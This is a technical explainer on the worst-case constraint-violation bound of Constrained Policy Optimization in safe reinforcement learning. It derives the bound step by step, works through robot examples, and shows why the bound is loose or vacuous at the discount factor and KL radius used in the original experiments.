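# The worst-case constraint-violation bound of Constrained Policy Optimization and why it is loose

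## What does Constrained Policy Optimization promise about one update?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. CPO adds a second number, a cost, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a fixed limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for tasks where a bad trial can do harm, such as training a factory robot arm that could injure someone while it learns to assemble a product. Primal-dual (or Lagrangian) methods, which raise a penalty on cost whenever the cost exceeds the limit, offer guarantees only about the behaviour they converge to. CPO came with a guarantee for every update, given in Proposition 2 of the paper. This inequality, the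 *violation bound*, caps how far one update can carry the expected cost over the limit.

### A robot, a zone and a limit

In the Circle experiments of Achiam and colleagues, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends in the unsafe zone beyond a boundary line. At each step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, speed and joint angles) and takes an *action*. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

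Later costs count for less. A cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite when the robot runs forever. All the CPO experiments use γ = 0.995, so a cost 200 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 200 here. This number is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps matter.

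The *cost return* J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π:

J_C(π) = E[ C_0 + γ·C_1 + γ²·C_2 + … ]

where C_t is the cost at step t. A robot that sits in the zone for ever has a cost return of 200, and no policy can do worse. In general, if the cost per step lies between 0 and c_max, no cost return can exceed c_max/(1−γ), the *trivial ceiling*.

The *cost limit* d is the largest cost return that the designer will accept. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem with a reward and one or more costs limited in this way. A policy is *feasible* if it respects every limit. The argument below uses one cost, but it applies to each cost when there are several, each with its own limit.

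Achiam (2021), CPO's lead author, gives two reasons in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for not simply subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. Nobody can tell before training which penalty weight corresponds to a given safety requirement, and a weight that works at the end of training may not keep the agent safe during it. The 2017 experiments support the first reason. On a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of 1 produced policies with very large costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

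One more quantity describes where the robot spends its time. The *discounted state distribution* d^π gives each state its share of the discounted visits:

d^π(s) = (1−γ)·[ P(s_0 = s) + γ·P(s_1 = s) + γ²·P(s_2 = s) + … ]

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. (d^π is unrelated to the limit d.) The cost return is the average cost per step under d^π, multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.995 the effective horizon is 200, so a robot that spends 5 per cent of its discounted time in the zone has a cost return of 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is the limit that Achiam and colleagues set for two of their Circle robots. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) omits this factor of 1/(1−γ) from its formula for the return in terms of visits.

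### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has run

CPO learns in rounds. In round k, the robot runs its current policy π_k, and the algorithm uses the recorded data to pick the next policy, π_{k+1}. To respect the limit, the algorithm would have to know J_C(π_{k+1}) before the robot has run π_{k+1}. Estimating one policy's return from another policy's data is called *off-policy evaluation*, and it is hard. CPO replaces this problem with an easier one and bounds the resulting error.

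The easier quantity is based on the *cost advantage*, A_C(s,a). This is how much more future cost the robot should expect if it takes action a in state s, rather than an action chosen by the old policy, and follows the old policy afterwards. Suppose the robot stands at the edge of the zone, where the old policy goes forward with probability 1/3 and turns away with probability 2/3. Its expected future cost is 14 if it goes forward and 11 if it turns away, so the old policy's average is 12, and the cost advantages are +2 and −1. Their average under the old policy's probabilities is zero, as it is in every state. If a new policy goes forward with probability 0.4, its average cost advantage at the edge is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

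An exact identity, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, connects these local numbers to the whole return:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from d^{π′} and a from π′

Here π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, and A_C is the old policy's cost advantage. The old data contain no samples from d^{π′}, the distribution of states that the new policy will visit. CPO therefore uses the old policy's state distribution, d^π, instead. The resulting estimate of the new policy's return is called the *surrogate*.

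Suppose the old policy has a cost return of 8, the edge accounts for 5 per cent of its discounted visits, and the new policy differs from the old one only there. The cost advantage averaged over the old policy's states is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Multiplying this by the effective horizon of 200 gives 2, and adding the old cost return gives a surrogate of 10. If the limit is 10, the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint.

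But suppose a dip into the zone brings the robot back to the same edge within a few steps, while turning away sends it on a long lap. The new policy then reaches the edge more often than the old one did, say in 5.4 per cent of its discounted visits. The exact identity gives 8 + 200 × 0.054 × 0.2 = 10.16. The true cost return is over the limit, although the surrogate was on it. The data contain no noise, so the whole discrepancy comes from the shift in which states the robot visits.

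That shift is small when the new policy is close to the old one. The surrogate and the true return agree to first order in the policy's parameters, so for very small changes the error shrinks faster than the change itself. Relying on the surrogate therefore requires a way to keep the policies close, and so a measure of the distance between them. The simplest is *total variation (TV) distance*, half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. At the edge it is ½(|0.4 − 1/3| + |0.6 − 2/3|), or about 0.067. CPO limits the *KL divergence*, which for a new distribution p and an old one q is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all actions. At the edge this is about 0.0097. Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV distance above by √(KL/2), which is about 0.070 in this example, close to the actual 0.067.

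### The update and its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues first wrote down an update that would never break the limit at all. It requires the surrogate *plus* a penalty to stay under d, where the penalty grows with the square root of the average KL divergence and is large enough to cover the worst possible error of the surrogate. For discount factors close to 1 the penalty becomes so steep that the policy could hardly move. They gave up the penalty and put a fixed fence around the old policy instead. In the ideal CPO update, equation 10 of the paper, π_{k+1} is the policy π that solves

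maximise E[ A(s,a) ], with s drawn from d^{π_k} and a from π

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ] ≤ d, with the same s and a,

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

The top line is the reward surrogate without its constants, where A is the reward counterpart of A_C. The middle line requires the cost surrogate to stay under the limit. The last line defines the *trust region*, the set of new policies whose KL divergence from the old policy, averaged over the old policy's states, is at most δ. This δ is called the *KL radius*, and the paper's experiments set it to 0.01. With that radius, the robot could shift its probabilities in every state as much as it did at the edge, from 1/3 to 0.4, and be just inside the trust region.

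Removing the penalty reopens the gap between the surrogate and the truth, and Proposition 2 puts a ceiling on it. If π_{k+1} solves the update above, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

The cost return of the new policy is at most the limit plus an extra term. That term is the product of the square root of twice the KL radius, the discount factor and the *maximum cost advantage* ε_C, divided by the square of one minus the discount factor. ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the old policy's cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. The 0.2 at the edge is one such average. The states include those the robot hardly ever reaches, and because of the absolute value, a state where the new policy is far *safer* than the old one also counts. ε_C depends on the new policy, so its value is unknown until the update has produced that policy.

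The factor √(2δ) comes from using Pinsker's inequality to convert the KL radius δ into a bound on TV distance. The horizon is squared because the proof multiplies one horizon for summing costs over time by another for the drift in visited states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which derives a bound of the same type for a related algorithm, notes that the bound therefore loosens as γ approaches 1, unless δ shrinks to match.

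### What falls under the guarantee

The ceiling is measured from the limit d, not from the old policy's cost, so overshoots do not add up from one update to the next. Suppose d is 10 and the hundredth update lands at 10.16. The next update is not allowed a further overshoot on top of 10.16, because its surrogate has to come back under 10. The ceiling itself still moves a little with each update, because it depends on ε_C. The paper's Proposition 1 gives a guarantee of the same form for reward, but it limits the loss relative to the previous policy, so a long run of updates could in principle lose a little reward every time.

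Proposition 2 applies only if the new policy solves the update. When the old policy is feasible, a solution always exists, because keeping the old policy satisfies both constraints. After an overshoot, keeping it no longer does, and the trust region may contain no policy whose surrogate is under the limit. The update then has no solution, and the proposition does not apply. Kushwaha and colleagues state the proposition for a feasible old policy, but the proof also works for an infeasible one, provided that the update can be solved.

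The violation bound depends just as much on the cost constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, attaches the bound to the plain trust-region update, which has no cost constraint. As written, that claim is false, because nothing in the plain update keeps the cost near d. The mistake is probably just a wrong equation number.

The theorem also assumes that the update is solved exactly, using exact quantities. *CSPO* (2026), a later algorithm paper that uses CPO as a baseline, calls the ideal update intractable, and implementations of CPO solve a local approximation to it. Implementations also estimate the advantages and the current cost return from finite samples, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that neither its own bounds nor those of the CPO paper account for errors in those estimates. However, the theorem holds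 for any kind of policy, including a neural network of any design, provided that the old policy belongs to the set being searched.

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee only bounds an expected cost, so individual runs can far exceed the limit. With a limit of 10, a policy is feasible if the robot avoids the zone entirely in nineteen runs out of twenty and stays in it for the whole of the twentieth. The bound doesn't protect any particular state either. J_C averages over the robot's possible starting states, and the expected cost from one of them could be many times the limit. People who need stronger guarantees use different constraints. Achiam lists several that the CMDP framework can accommodate: a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some amount, a cap on the average cost in the worst fraction of cases, or a separate limit for each state. Kushwaha and colleagues add requirements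 that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook, warns against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions as they arise. Part of the reasoning behind this warning also applies to CPO, which constrains the same expected cost as Lagrangian methods.

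The violation bound applies to each update separately, so it does not directly limit the total harm done during training. It would still hold if each of a thousand updates produced a policy with the largest violation the bound allows, and the robot would have run all thousand policies to gather data. Achiam recommends measuring the harm during training directly, with a figure such as the average cost over the whole of training. Proposition 2 limits that average only because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

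### "Tight" in the paper and "tight" for the reader

Theorem 1, the general result behind Proposition 2, gives lower and upper bounds on the difference between two policies' returns. Achiam and colleagues call these bounds tight because the difference and both bounds are zero when the two policies are the same. This does not establish how close Proposition 2's worst-case bound is to the actual constraint violation.

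This is true, and the paper uses it to show that the penalised update always has a solution when training starts from a feasible policy. But it is a very weak statement about accuracy. If the error term in Theorem 1 were a million times larger, the three quantities would still vanish when the policies coincide, so the bound would still be tight in the same sense. The paper also describes its bounds as *tighter* than those of earlier work because they use the average divergence between the policies rather than the largest divergence in any state. That is a real improvement, but a comparison with older bounds does not show how close the new ones are to the true values.

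The bound is needed only when the two policies differ, so what matters is how close it is to the actual cost return in that case. It should at least be below the trivial ceiling, the highest cost return any policy could have. A bound above that ceiling is *vacuous*, meaning that it is correct but excludes nothing. For the robot at the edge, with ε_C = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the violation bound is about 1,136, while the true cost return is 10.16 and no policy can exceed 200. This one mild example doesn't show that the bound is always loose, because a bound that has to hold for every CMDP may be far above the true cost return in most of them and still be exact in a few.

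## How is the violation bound derived?

The proof of Proposition 2 starts with an exact formula for the difference between two policies' cost returns, replaces the one quantity that nobody can measure in advance, and bounds the resulting error. Researchers had been bounding the same error for rewards since 2002, and CPO's proof changes their argument in only a few places.

### The exact formula and its error term

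Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance-difference identity as a lemma, and *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) describes it as the basis of trust region policy optimization, the method on which CPO builds. The proof is an exercise in cancellation. Let V_C(s) be the expected discounted cost of following the old policy π from state s onwards. Run the new policy π′ and at each step t write down

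C_t + γ·V_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

with the weight γ^t. In the sum over all steps the V_C terms cancel in pairs, because step t adds γ^{t+1}·V_C(s_{t+1}) and step t+1 subtracts it again. Only the costs and −V_C(s_0) survive. The discounted costs have the expected sum J_C(π′), and V_C(s_0) has the expected value J_C(π), so the total is J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

Each entry is also a cost advantage, once we average over the next state. It consists of the immediate cost of the action plus the old policy's future cost from the next state, minus the old policy's future cost from the present state. The difference between the two returns is therefore the discounted sum of the old policy's cost advantages along the path of the new policy. Grouping the terms by state instead of by time gives

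J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^{π′}(s)·Ā_C(s)

where Ā_C(s) is the cost advantage in state s averaged over the new policy's actions. In this notation, ε_C is the maximum of |Ā_C(s)| over s. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1−γ, so that returns become averages per step, but this rescales both sides of the identity equally and leaves its form unchanged.

Now write d^{π′} as d^π plus the difference d^{π′} − d^π:

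J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π(s)·Ā_C(s) + 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s [d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s)]·Ā_C(s)

The first two terms on the right are the surrogate. The last sum is its error, and the bounds below all limit that sum. Both factors in the sum are zero when the two policies are the same, and for small policy changes both grow in proportion to the change. Halving the change therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, which is why the surrogate agrees with the true return to first order.

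Everything can be computed exactly for a robot with only two states, outside the zone and inside it. The robot starts outside, γ is 0.9, and each step in the zone has a cost of 1. From outside, the old policy enters the zone with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.3. From inside, the robot always leaves on the next step. The old policy's cost return is 1.525. Ā_C is 0.0763 outside and zero inside, where the robot has no choice to make. The old policy spends 84.75 per cent of its discounted time outside, so the surrogate for the new policy is 1.525 + 10 × 0.8475 × 0.0763 = 2.172. The new policy spends 78.74 per cent of its discounted time outside, so the error term is 10 × (0.7874 − 0.8475) × 0.0763 = −0.046, and the true cost return is 2.126.

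The surrogate was too high for this robot but too low for the earlier robot at the edge of the zone. A bound that holds for every problem has to allow for the harmful case, where the surrogate is too low.

### Mixing a little of a new policy into the old one

Kakade and Langford bounded the error for a restricted kind of update. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, takes a promising candidate policy σ and mixes a small share α of it into the old policy:

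π_new(a|s) = (1−α)·π(a|s) + α·σ(a|s)

This is the same as tossing a biased coin at every step and following σ with probability α. With probability (1−α)^t the coin has not yet selected σ before step t, and then the state at step t has exactly the distribution it would have under the old policy. If the coin has selected σ at least once, the state could be anywhere. In that case the average advantage of σ may be off by up to 2ε, where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the advantage averaged over σ's actions. Adding up these errors over time, with discounting, leads to their bound for rewards:

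J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1−γ) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α)) ]

Here 𝔸 is the advantage of σ averaged over the states the old policy visits. The first part of the bracket is the predicted gain, and the second is the penalty for the shift in states.

Later papers often replace the denominator, 1−γ(1−α), with something simpler. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use 1−γ, which makes the total penalty 2εγα²/(1−γ)², and remark that their version is slightly weaker. The size of the difference depends on α. At γ = 0.995 and α = 0.1, the original denominator is 0.1045 and its replacement is 0.005, so the simplified penalty is about 21 times as large.

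"Slightly" is fair for the step sizes that conservative policy iteration takes. Kakade and Langford set α to (1−γ)𝔸/(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, and show that each update then improves the normalised return by at least 𝔸²/(8R). Since 𝔸 cannot exceed R in their normalised units, α is at most (1−γ)/4, and the two versions of the penalty differ by less than 25 per cent. However, at γ = 0.995 this rule lets the new policy follow the candidate in at most one action out of 800, so the guaranteed improvement comes with very slow learning. Kakade and Langford add that their bound is exact for every α in a two-state example, but they do not give the example.

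### Any two policies

An update to a neural network does not produce a mixture of two policies, so the coin-tossing argument doesn't apply to it directly. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, searched at each iteration for the policy that maximises a lower bound on improvement. Their Theorem 3.5 measures the change by the largest difference between the policies in any state. In the notation used here, the theorem gives

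J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π(s)·Ā(s) − γ/(1−γ)² · max_s Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| · ½[max_s Ā(s) − min_s Ā(s)]

where Ā(s) is the reward counterpart of Ā_C(s). The last factor is half the spread of the averaged advantages. It can replace their largest absolute value because the differences d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s) add up to zero, so adding a constant to Ā in every state leaves the error unchanged. For the robot at the edge, whose averaged cost advantage is 0.2 in one state and zero in all others, half the spread is 0.1 while ε_C is 0.2. CPO's bound uses ε_C and so gives away a factor of two in that example.

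In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021), a longer journal article with the same main title as the 2013 paper, Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues kept the half-spread but replaced the maximum over states with an average over d^π. They point out that this strictly improves on the 2013 theorem. When two policies are compared using the old policy's data, their bound is also at least as tight as CPO's, because half the spread never exceeds the largest absolute value.

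Schulman and colleagues proposed trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm for training neural-network policies without cost constraints. Their Theorem 1 is the best-known member of this family:

J(π′) ≥ surrogate − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

In this bound, α is the largest TV distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The first proof extends the coin argument using *coupling*. If two policies differ by a TV distance of at most α, one can draw their actions from shared random numbers so that they agree with probability at least 1−α. Two copies of the robot that start in the same state and share random numbers then move identically until their actions first differ.

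The surrogate already accounts for the effect of the first disagreement. Its error comes from runs in which the policies disagree again later, and this is why the penalty contains α². Summing over time gives

4εγα²/[(1−γ)·(1−γ(1−α))]

which contains the same denominator as Kakade and Langford's bound. Schulman and colleagues then replace the second factor by 1−γ to reach the published form. The (1−γ)² in TRPO's theorem is thus partly a choice of presentation, made in the last line of the proof.

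The second proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" uses matrices to expand the effect of a policy change to second order. The first-order term equals the change predicted by the surrogate. The remaining term contains the change in transition probabilities twice, and bounding each matrix in that term gives the same penalty as the first proof. CPO's proof also uses this matrix approach.

Schulman and colleagues first considered an algorithm that maximises the lower bound. They converted TV distance into KL divergence and obtained a penalty of 4εγ/(1−γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state. At γ = 0.995 the coefficient is 159,200ε, so a KL divergence of 0.01 in a single state incurs a penalty of 1,592ε. The algorithm would never take a step that large, because the surrogate's predicted gain is at most 200ε, given that each averaged advantage is at most ε and the effective horizon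 is 200.

Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, but limiting it in every state was impractical because it requires one constraint per state. TRPO limits the *average* KL divergence instead, which they called a heuristic because their theorem covered only the maximum. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still quotes the maximum version, with the same factor of 4 and the same (1−γ)².

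### An average in place of a maximum

Achiam (2016) proved the missing theorem for average divergence in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*. The maximum divergence over all states is hard to use when the full set of states is unknown, and it cannot be estimated efficiently from samples. The average over the states that the old policy visits is easy to estimate because those states are in the recorded data. Achiam proved the lower bound for rewards. The CPO paper added the matching upper bound and credited Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent improvement bound.

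The average TV distance can be much smaller than the maximum. In the edge example the maximum is 0.067, but the policies differ in only 5 per cent of the old policy's discounted visits, so the average is 0.0033, twenty times smaller.

The upper bound for costs needed no new mathematics. A lower bound on the return of −C is an upper bound on the return of C, so the reward theorem already contained it. Stating it was still useful, since it turned a result about improving policies into one about constraint violations. Theorem 1 of the CPO paper gives both directions, Corollary 1 gives the lower bound for rewards, and Corollary 2 gives the upper bound for costs:

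J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π(s)·Ā_C(s) + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · E[ TV(s) ], with s drawn from d^π

TV(s) is the total variation (TV) distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. Corollary 3 replaces the average TV distance with an expression in terms of KL divergence.

The bound still contains one maximum over states, inside ε_C. Achiam acknowledged in the 2016 paper that an algorithm that requires ε can either use a worst-case value and take steps that are too cautious, or use a reasonable guess and risk a worse policy.

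TRPO's theorem follows from Corollary 1 in two steps. First, the average TV distance is at most the maximum, α. Second, the averaged advantage in any state is at most 2α times the largest single advantage, ε, because the old policy's average is zero and the new policy's average can differ from zero only through shifts in probability between actions. Substituting both bounds into the penalty gives 2γ·(2αε)·α/(1−γ)², which equals TRPO's 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

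TRPO's penalty contains the square of the policy change, while CPO's violation bound contains √δ, which measures the change to the first power. The other factor of the change is inside ε_C, which also shrinks as the policies approach each other in every state. But a small *average* divergence does not guarantee a small ε_C, because the new policy may behave quite differently in a state that the old one rarely visits.

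Theorem 1 holds for any function f of the state, with C + γf(s′) − f(s) in place of the cost advantage. The corollaries set f to the old policy's value function, V_C. If f were the new policy's value function instead, the penalty would vanish and the theorem would become an exact equality. The penalty therefore comes from evaluating the new policy's actions with another policy's value function. Using the new policy's value function is impractical because it requires knowing the value function of every candidate policy before the search begins.

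Achiam also extended the 2016 bound to estimated advantages. If the estimate in state s is off by at most c(s) for any action, the coefficient of TV(s) inside the average rises from 2γε/(1−γ) to 2[c(s) + γε/(1−γ)]. Proposition 2 has no term for this estimation error.

### The proof, step by step

The following argument proves Corollary 2 and then Proposition 2. Achiam and colleagues write it out for problems with finitely many states and actions, so they can treat state distributions as vectors and transition probabilities as matrices. Let P_π be the matrix whose entry P_π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step under policy π. For a vector x, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

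Step 1: separate the shift in states from the advantages. The error of the surrogate is a sum of products, 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s [d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s)]·Ā_C(s). Hölder's inequality says that such a sum is at most the total absolute size of one list times the largest absolute entry of the other:

|error| ≤ 1/(1−γ) · ‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ · ε_C

This is Lemma 2 of the paper. The first factor 1/(1−γ) enters here, from the performance-difference identity. The inequality discards information about which states the new policy visits more often, so it gives the same result whether the extra visits go to the most dangerous state or to a harmless one.

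Hölder's inequality allows many ways to measure the two lists, and the paper uses the sum of absolute values for one and the maximum for the other. Achiam and colleagues remark that other choices might lead to new and useful bounds.

Step 2: trace the shift in states back to the change in transitions. A discounted visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from the state before. If μ is the distribution of starting states, then

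d^π = (1−γ)·μ + γ·P_π·d^π

and the same equation holds for π′. Subtract one from the other, as Metelli and colleagues do. The starting distribution drops out:

d^{π′} − d^π = γ·P_{π′}·(d^{π′} − d^π) + γ·(P_{π′} − P_π)·d^π

Collecting the difference on the left and solving for it gives

d^{π′} − d^π = γ·(I − γP_{π′})⁻¹·(P_{π′} − P_π)·d^π

where I is the identity matrix. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the states that the old policy visits, then moves some probability to different next states because the new policy acts differently, and finally follows this displaced probability through all later steps under the new policy. The equation is exact, so nothing is lost here.

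The two-state robot example confirms this. The new policy's probability of entering the zone is 0.1 higher, and the old policy spends 0.8475 of its discounted time outside, so after multiplication by γ = 0.9, about 0.076 of the distribution moves into the zone. Later steps partly undo this displacement, because a robot that has just entered the zone will be outside at the next step, while one that stayed outside may have entered by then. The inverse matrix accounts for all later steps by multiplying the displacement by 0.787, which reduces it to 0.060. This matches the rise in the zone's share of discounted time, from 0.1525 to 0.2126.

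Step 3: bound the inverse matrix. It equals an infinite sum:

(I − γP_{π′})⁻¹ = I + γP_{π′} + γ²P_{π′}² + …

A transition matrix moves probability between states without creating any, so multiplying a list by P_{π′} cannot increase the sum of its absolute values. The whole series therefore increases that sum by a factor of at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). Hence

‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖(P_{π′} − P_π)·d^π‖₁

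This step introduces the second factor of 1/(1−γ). It allows for displaced probability staying displaced forever, as it would if a wrong turn could never be corrected. For the two-state robot, it replaces the true factor of 0.787 with 10. Researchers trying to reduce the bound's dependence on γ look for a substitute for this step.

Step 4: turn the change in transitions into a change in actions. The probability of moving from s to s′ is an average over actions, so

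P_{π′}(s′|s) − P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a P(s′|s,a)·[π′(a|s) − π(a|s)]

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Applying this to the states and actions, and using the fact that the probabilities P(s′|s,a) add up to 1 over s′, gives

‖(P_{π′} − P_π)·d^π‖₁ ≤ Σ_s d^π(s)·Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| = 2·E[ TV(s) ], with s drawn from d^π

Together, steps 2 to 4 prove Lemma 3:

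‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[ TV(s) ]

The bound averages over the old policy's states because d^π is at the right-hand end of the identity in step 2. Earlier bounds used the maximum over all states instead. Applying the triangle inequality discards any cancellation between changes in action probabilities. For example, if two actions lead to the same next state, shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change where the robot goes, but it still adds to the TV distance.

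Substituting Lemma 3 into step 1 gives an error of at most 2γε_C/(1−γ)² times the average TV distance. Adding the surrogate completes Corollary 2.

Step 5: replace TV distance by KL divergence. In each state, Pinsker's inequality gives TV(s) ≤ √(KL(s)/2). The trust region limits the average of KL(s), not the average of its square root. Jensen's inequality supplies the connection, because the average of a set of square roots is never larger than the square root of their average:

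E[ TV(s) ] ≤ E[ √(KL(s)/2) ] ≤ √( ½·E[ KL(s) ] )

Suppose the KL divergence is 0.02 in half of the visits and zero in the other half. The average of its square root is then about 0.071, while the square root of its average is 0.1. Concentrating the policy change in a few states widens this gap.

Schulman and colleagues used a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality, without the factor ½. That form would make the extra term in the violation bound 41 per cent larger, with 2√δ in place of √(2δ). *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which takes TRPO's bound as its starting point for training language models, uses the sharper form, as CPO does.

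Step 6: insert the two constraints of the update. The new policy π_{k+1} satisfies the cost constraint, so its surrogate is at most d. It also lies in the trust region, so its average KL divergence is at most δ, and by step 5 its average TV distance is at most √(δ/2). Therefore

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · √(δ/2) = d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

because 2·√(δ/2) equals √(2δ). This is Proposition 2.

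Suppose both constraints hold with equality for the two-state robot. The limit is then the surrogate value, 2.172, and the KL radius is the actual average divergence, 0.0239. The violation bound is 3.67, while the true cost return is 2.13. No cost return can exceed 10 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is loose but not vacuous for a problem with such a short horizon.

The last step of the proof uses only the constraints, not the reward. Achiam and colleagues state Proposition 2 for the policy that solves the update, but the same bound holds for any policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint and lies in the trust region, even if a far better one was available. Stopping the optimiser early therefore preserves the cost guarantee, as long as the resulting policy satisfies both constraints.

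The reward guarantee, Proposition 1, does depend on the update maximising the reward surrogate. Its proof compares the new policy with the old one, whose reward surrogate is zero. Achiam and colleagues say that CPO inherits this guarantee, which is correct while the old policy is feasible. After an overshoot, the update can no longer keep the old policy, and the best policy that brings the cost surrogate back under the limit may have a negative reward surrogate. Proposition 1 can then fail even though Proposition 2 still holds.

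### Which way round is the KL divergence?

KL divergence is not symmetric. CPO averages KL(new‖old), while TRPO averages KL(old‖new), which uses the old policy's action probabilities as weights instead of the new policy's. For the robot at the edge, KL(new‖old) is 0.0097 and KL(old‖new) is 0.0095.

For small policy changes, both directions of the KL divergence have the same quadratic approximation, ½·(θ − θ_k)ᵀ·H·(θ − θ_k). Here θ and θ_k are the new and old policy parameters, and H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters. At the edge of the trust region, this approximation gives 0.0100. Both algorithms use it to compute their steps, so the direction of the divergence has little effect on an ordinary update.

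The proof works with either direction of the KL divergence. TV distance is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence in both directions, and nothing else in the argument depends on which policy comes first. The two trust regions still differ. Suppose the old policy takes an action with probability 0.009 and the new one never takes it, with the other probabilities scaled up in proportion. KL(new‖old) is about 0.009, which fits within a radius of 0.01, but KL(old‖new) is infinite. CPO's ideal update can therefore eliminate a rare action in a single step, while TRPO's cannot in any state that the old policy visits.

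## How large is the bound at the settings used in training?

At the settings of the CPO experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the number that multiplies ε_C in the violation bound is

√(2 × 0.01) × 0.995 / 0.005² = 0.1414 × 39,800 ≈ 5,629

so the guarantee reads J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + 5,629·ε_C. With costs of at most 1 per step the trivial ceiling is 200, so under a limit of 10 the bound is vacuous once ε_C exceeds 190/5,629, or about 0.034.

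The bound excludes nothing unless ε_C is below 0.034, which is very small. The robot at the edge of the zone moved a probability of 1/15 from turning away to going forward, and the future costs of those two actions differed by 3, so ε_C was 0.2. For the same shift to keep ε_C under 0.034, the two future costs could differ by no more than about half a time step in the zone, and the same would have to be true in every other state. To guarantee a cost return of at most 11 under a limit of 10, ε_C would have to be below 0.0002.

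Lowering the limit in advance doesn't help much. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) proves a violation bound for its own algorithm with the same extra term, but subtracts the discounted sum of an additional cost, imposed by the algorithm, from the limit d. Such a margin can offset some of the overshoot. But no policy has a negative cost return, so a designer with a limit of 10 can lower it by at most 10, which is enough to offset the extra term only if ε_C is at most 0.0018.

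### The KL radius and the maximum cost advantage

If ε_C stays fixed, the overshoot grows with the square root of δ, so a radius a hundred times smaller makes the overshoot only ten times smaller. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), a study of how coding details affect TRPO and a related algorithm, ran TRPO on a simulated humanoid with a radius of 0.07, which is larger than CPO's. That radius would raise the coefficient from 5,629 to about 14,900 at γ = 0.995.

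But ε_C also depends on how far the policy moves. Let Q_C(s,a) be the expected future cost after action a in state s. The cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions is then

Ā_C(s) = Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)]·Q_C(s,a)

because the old policy's own average advantage is zero. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, every Q_C lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The worst an update can do in state s is to take a probability of TV(s) away from an action with no future cost and give it to an action with the highest possible one, so |Ā_C(s)| is at most TV(s)/(1−γ).

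Suppose the KL divergence is at most δ in *every* state. Pinsker's inequality then gives

ε_C ≤ √(δ/2)/(1−γ)

which is 14.1 at CPO's settings. Substituting this into the violation bound turns the two square roots into δ, and the overshoot is at most

δγ/(1−γ)³ = 0.01 × 0.995 / 0.005³ = 79,600

or 398 times the trivial ceiling. This version falls faster as the radius shrinks, since it contains δ instead of √δ, but it has a third factor of the effective horizon. That factor comes from allowing a single action to decide whether the robot spends the rest of its life in the zone. Few actions in a running task matter that much, and for most updates the true ε_C will be well below 14.1. To make the bound informative at this radius, though, it would have to be about 400 times below.

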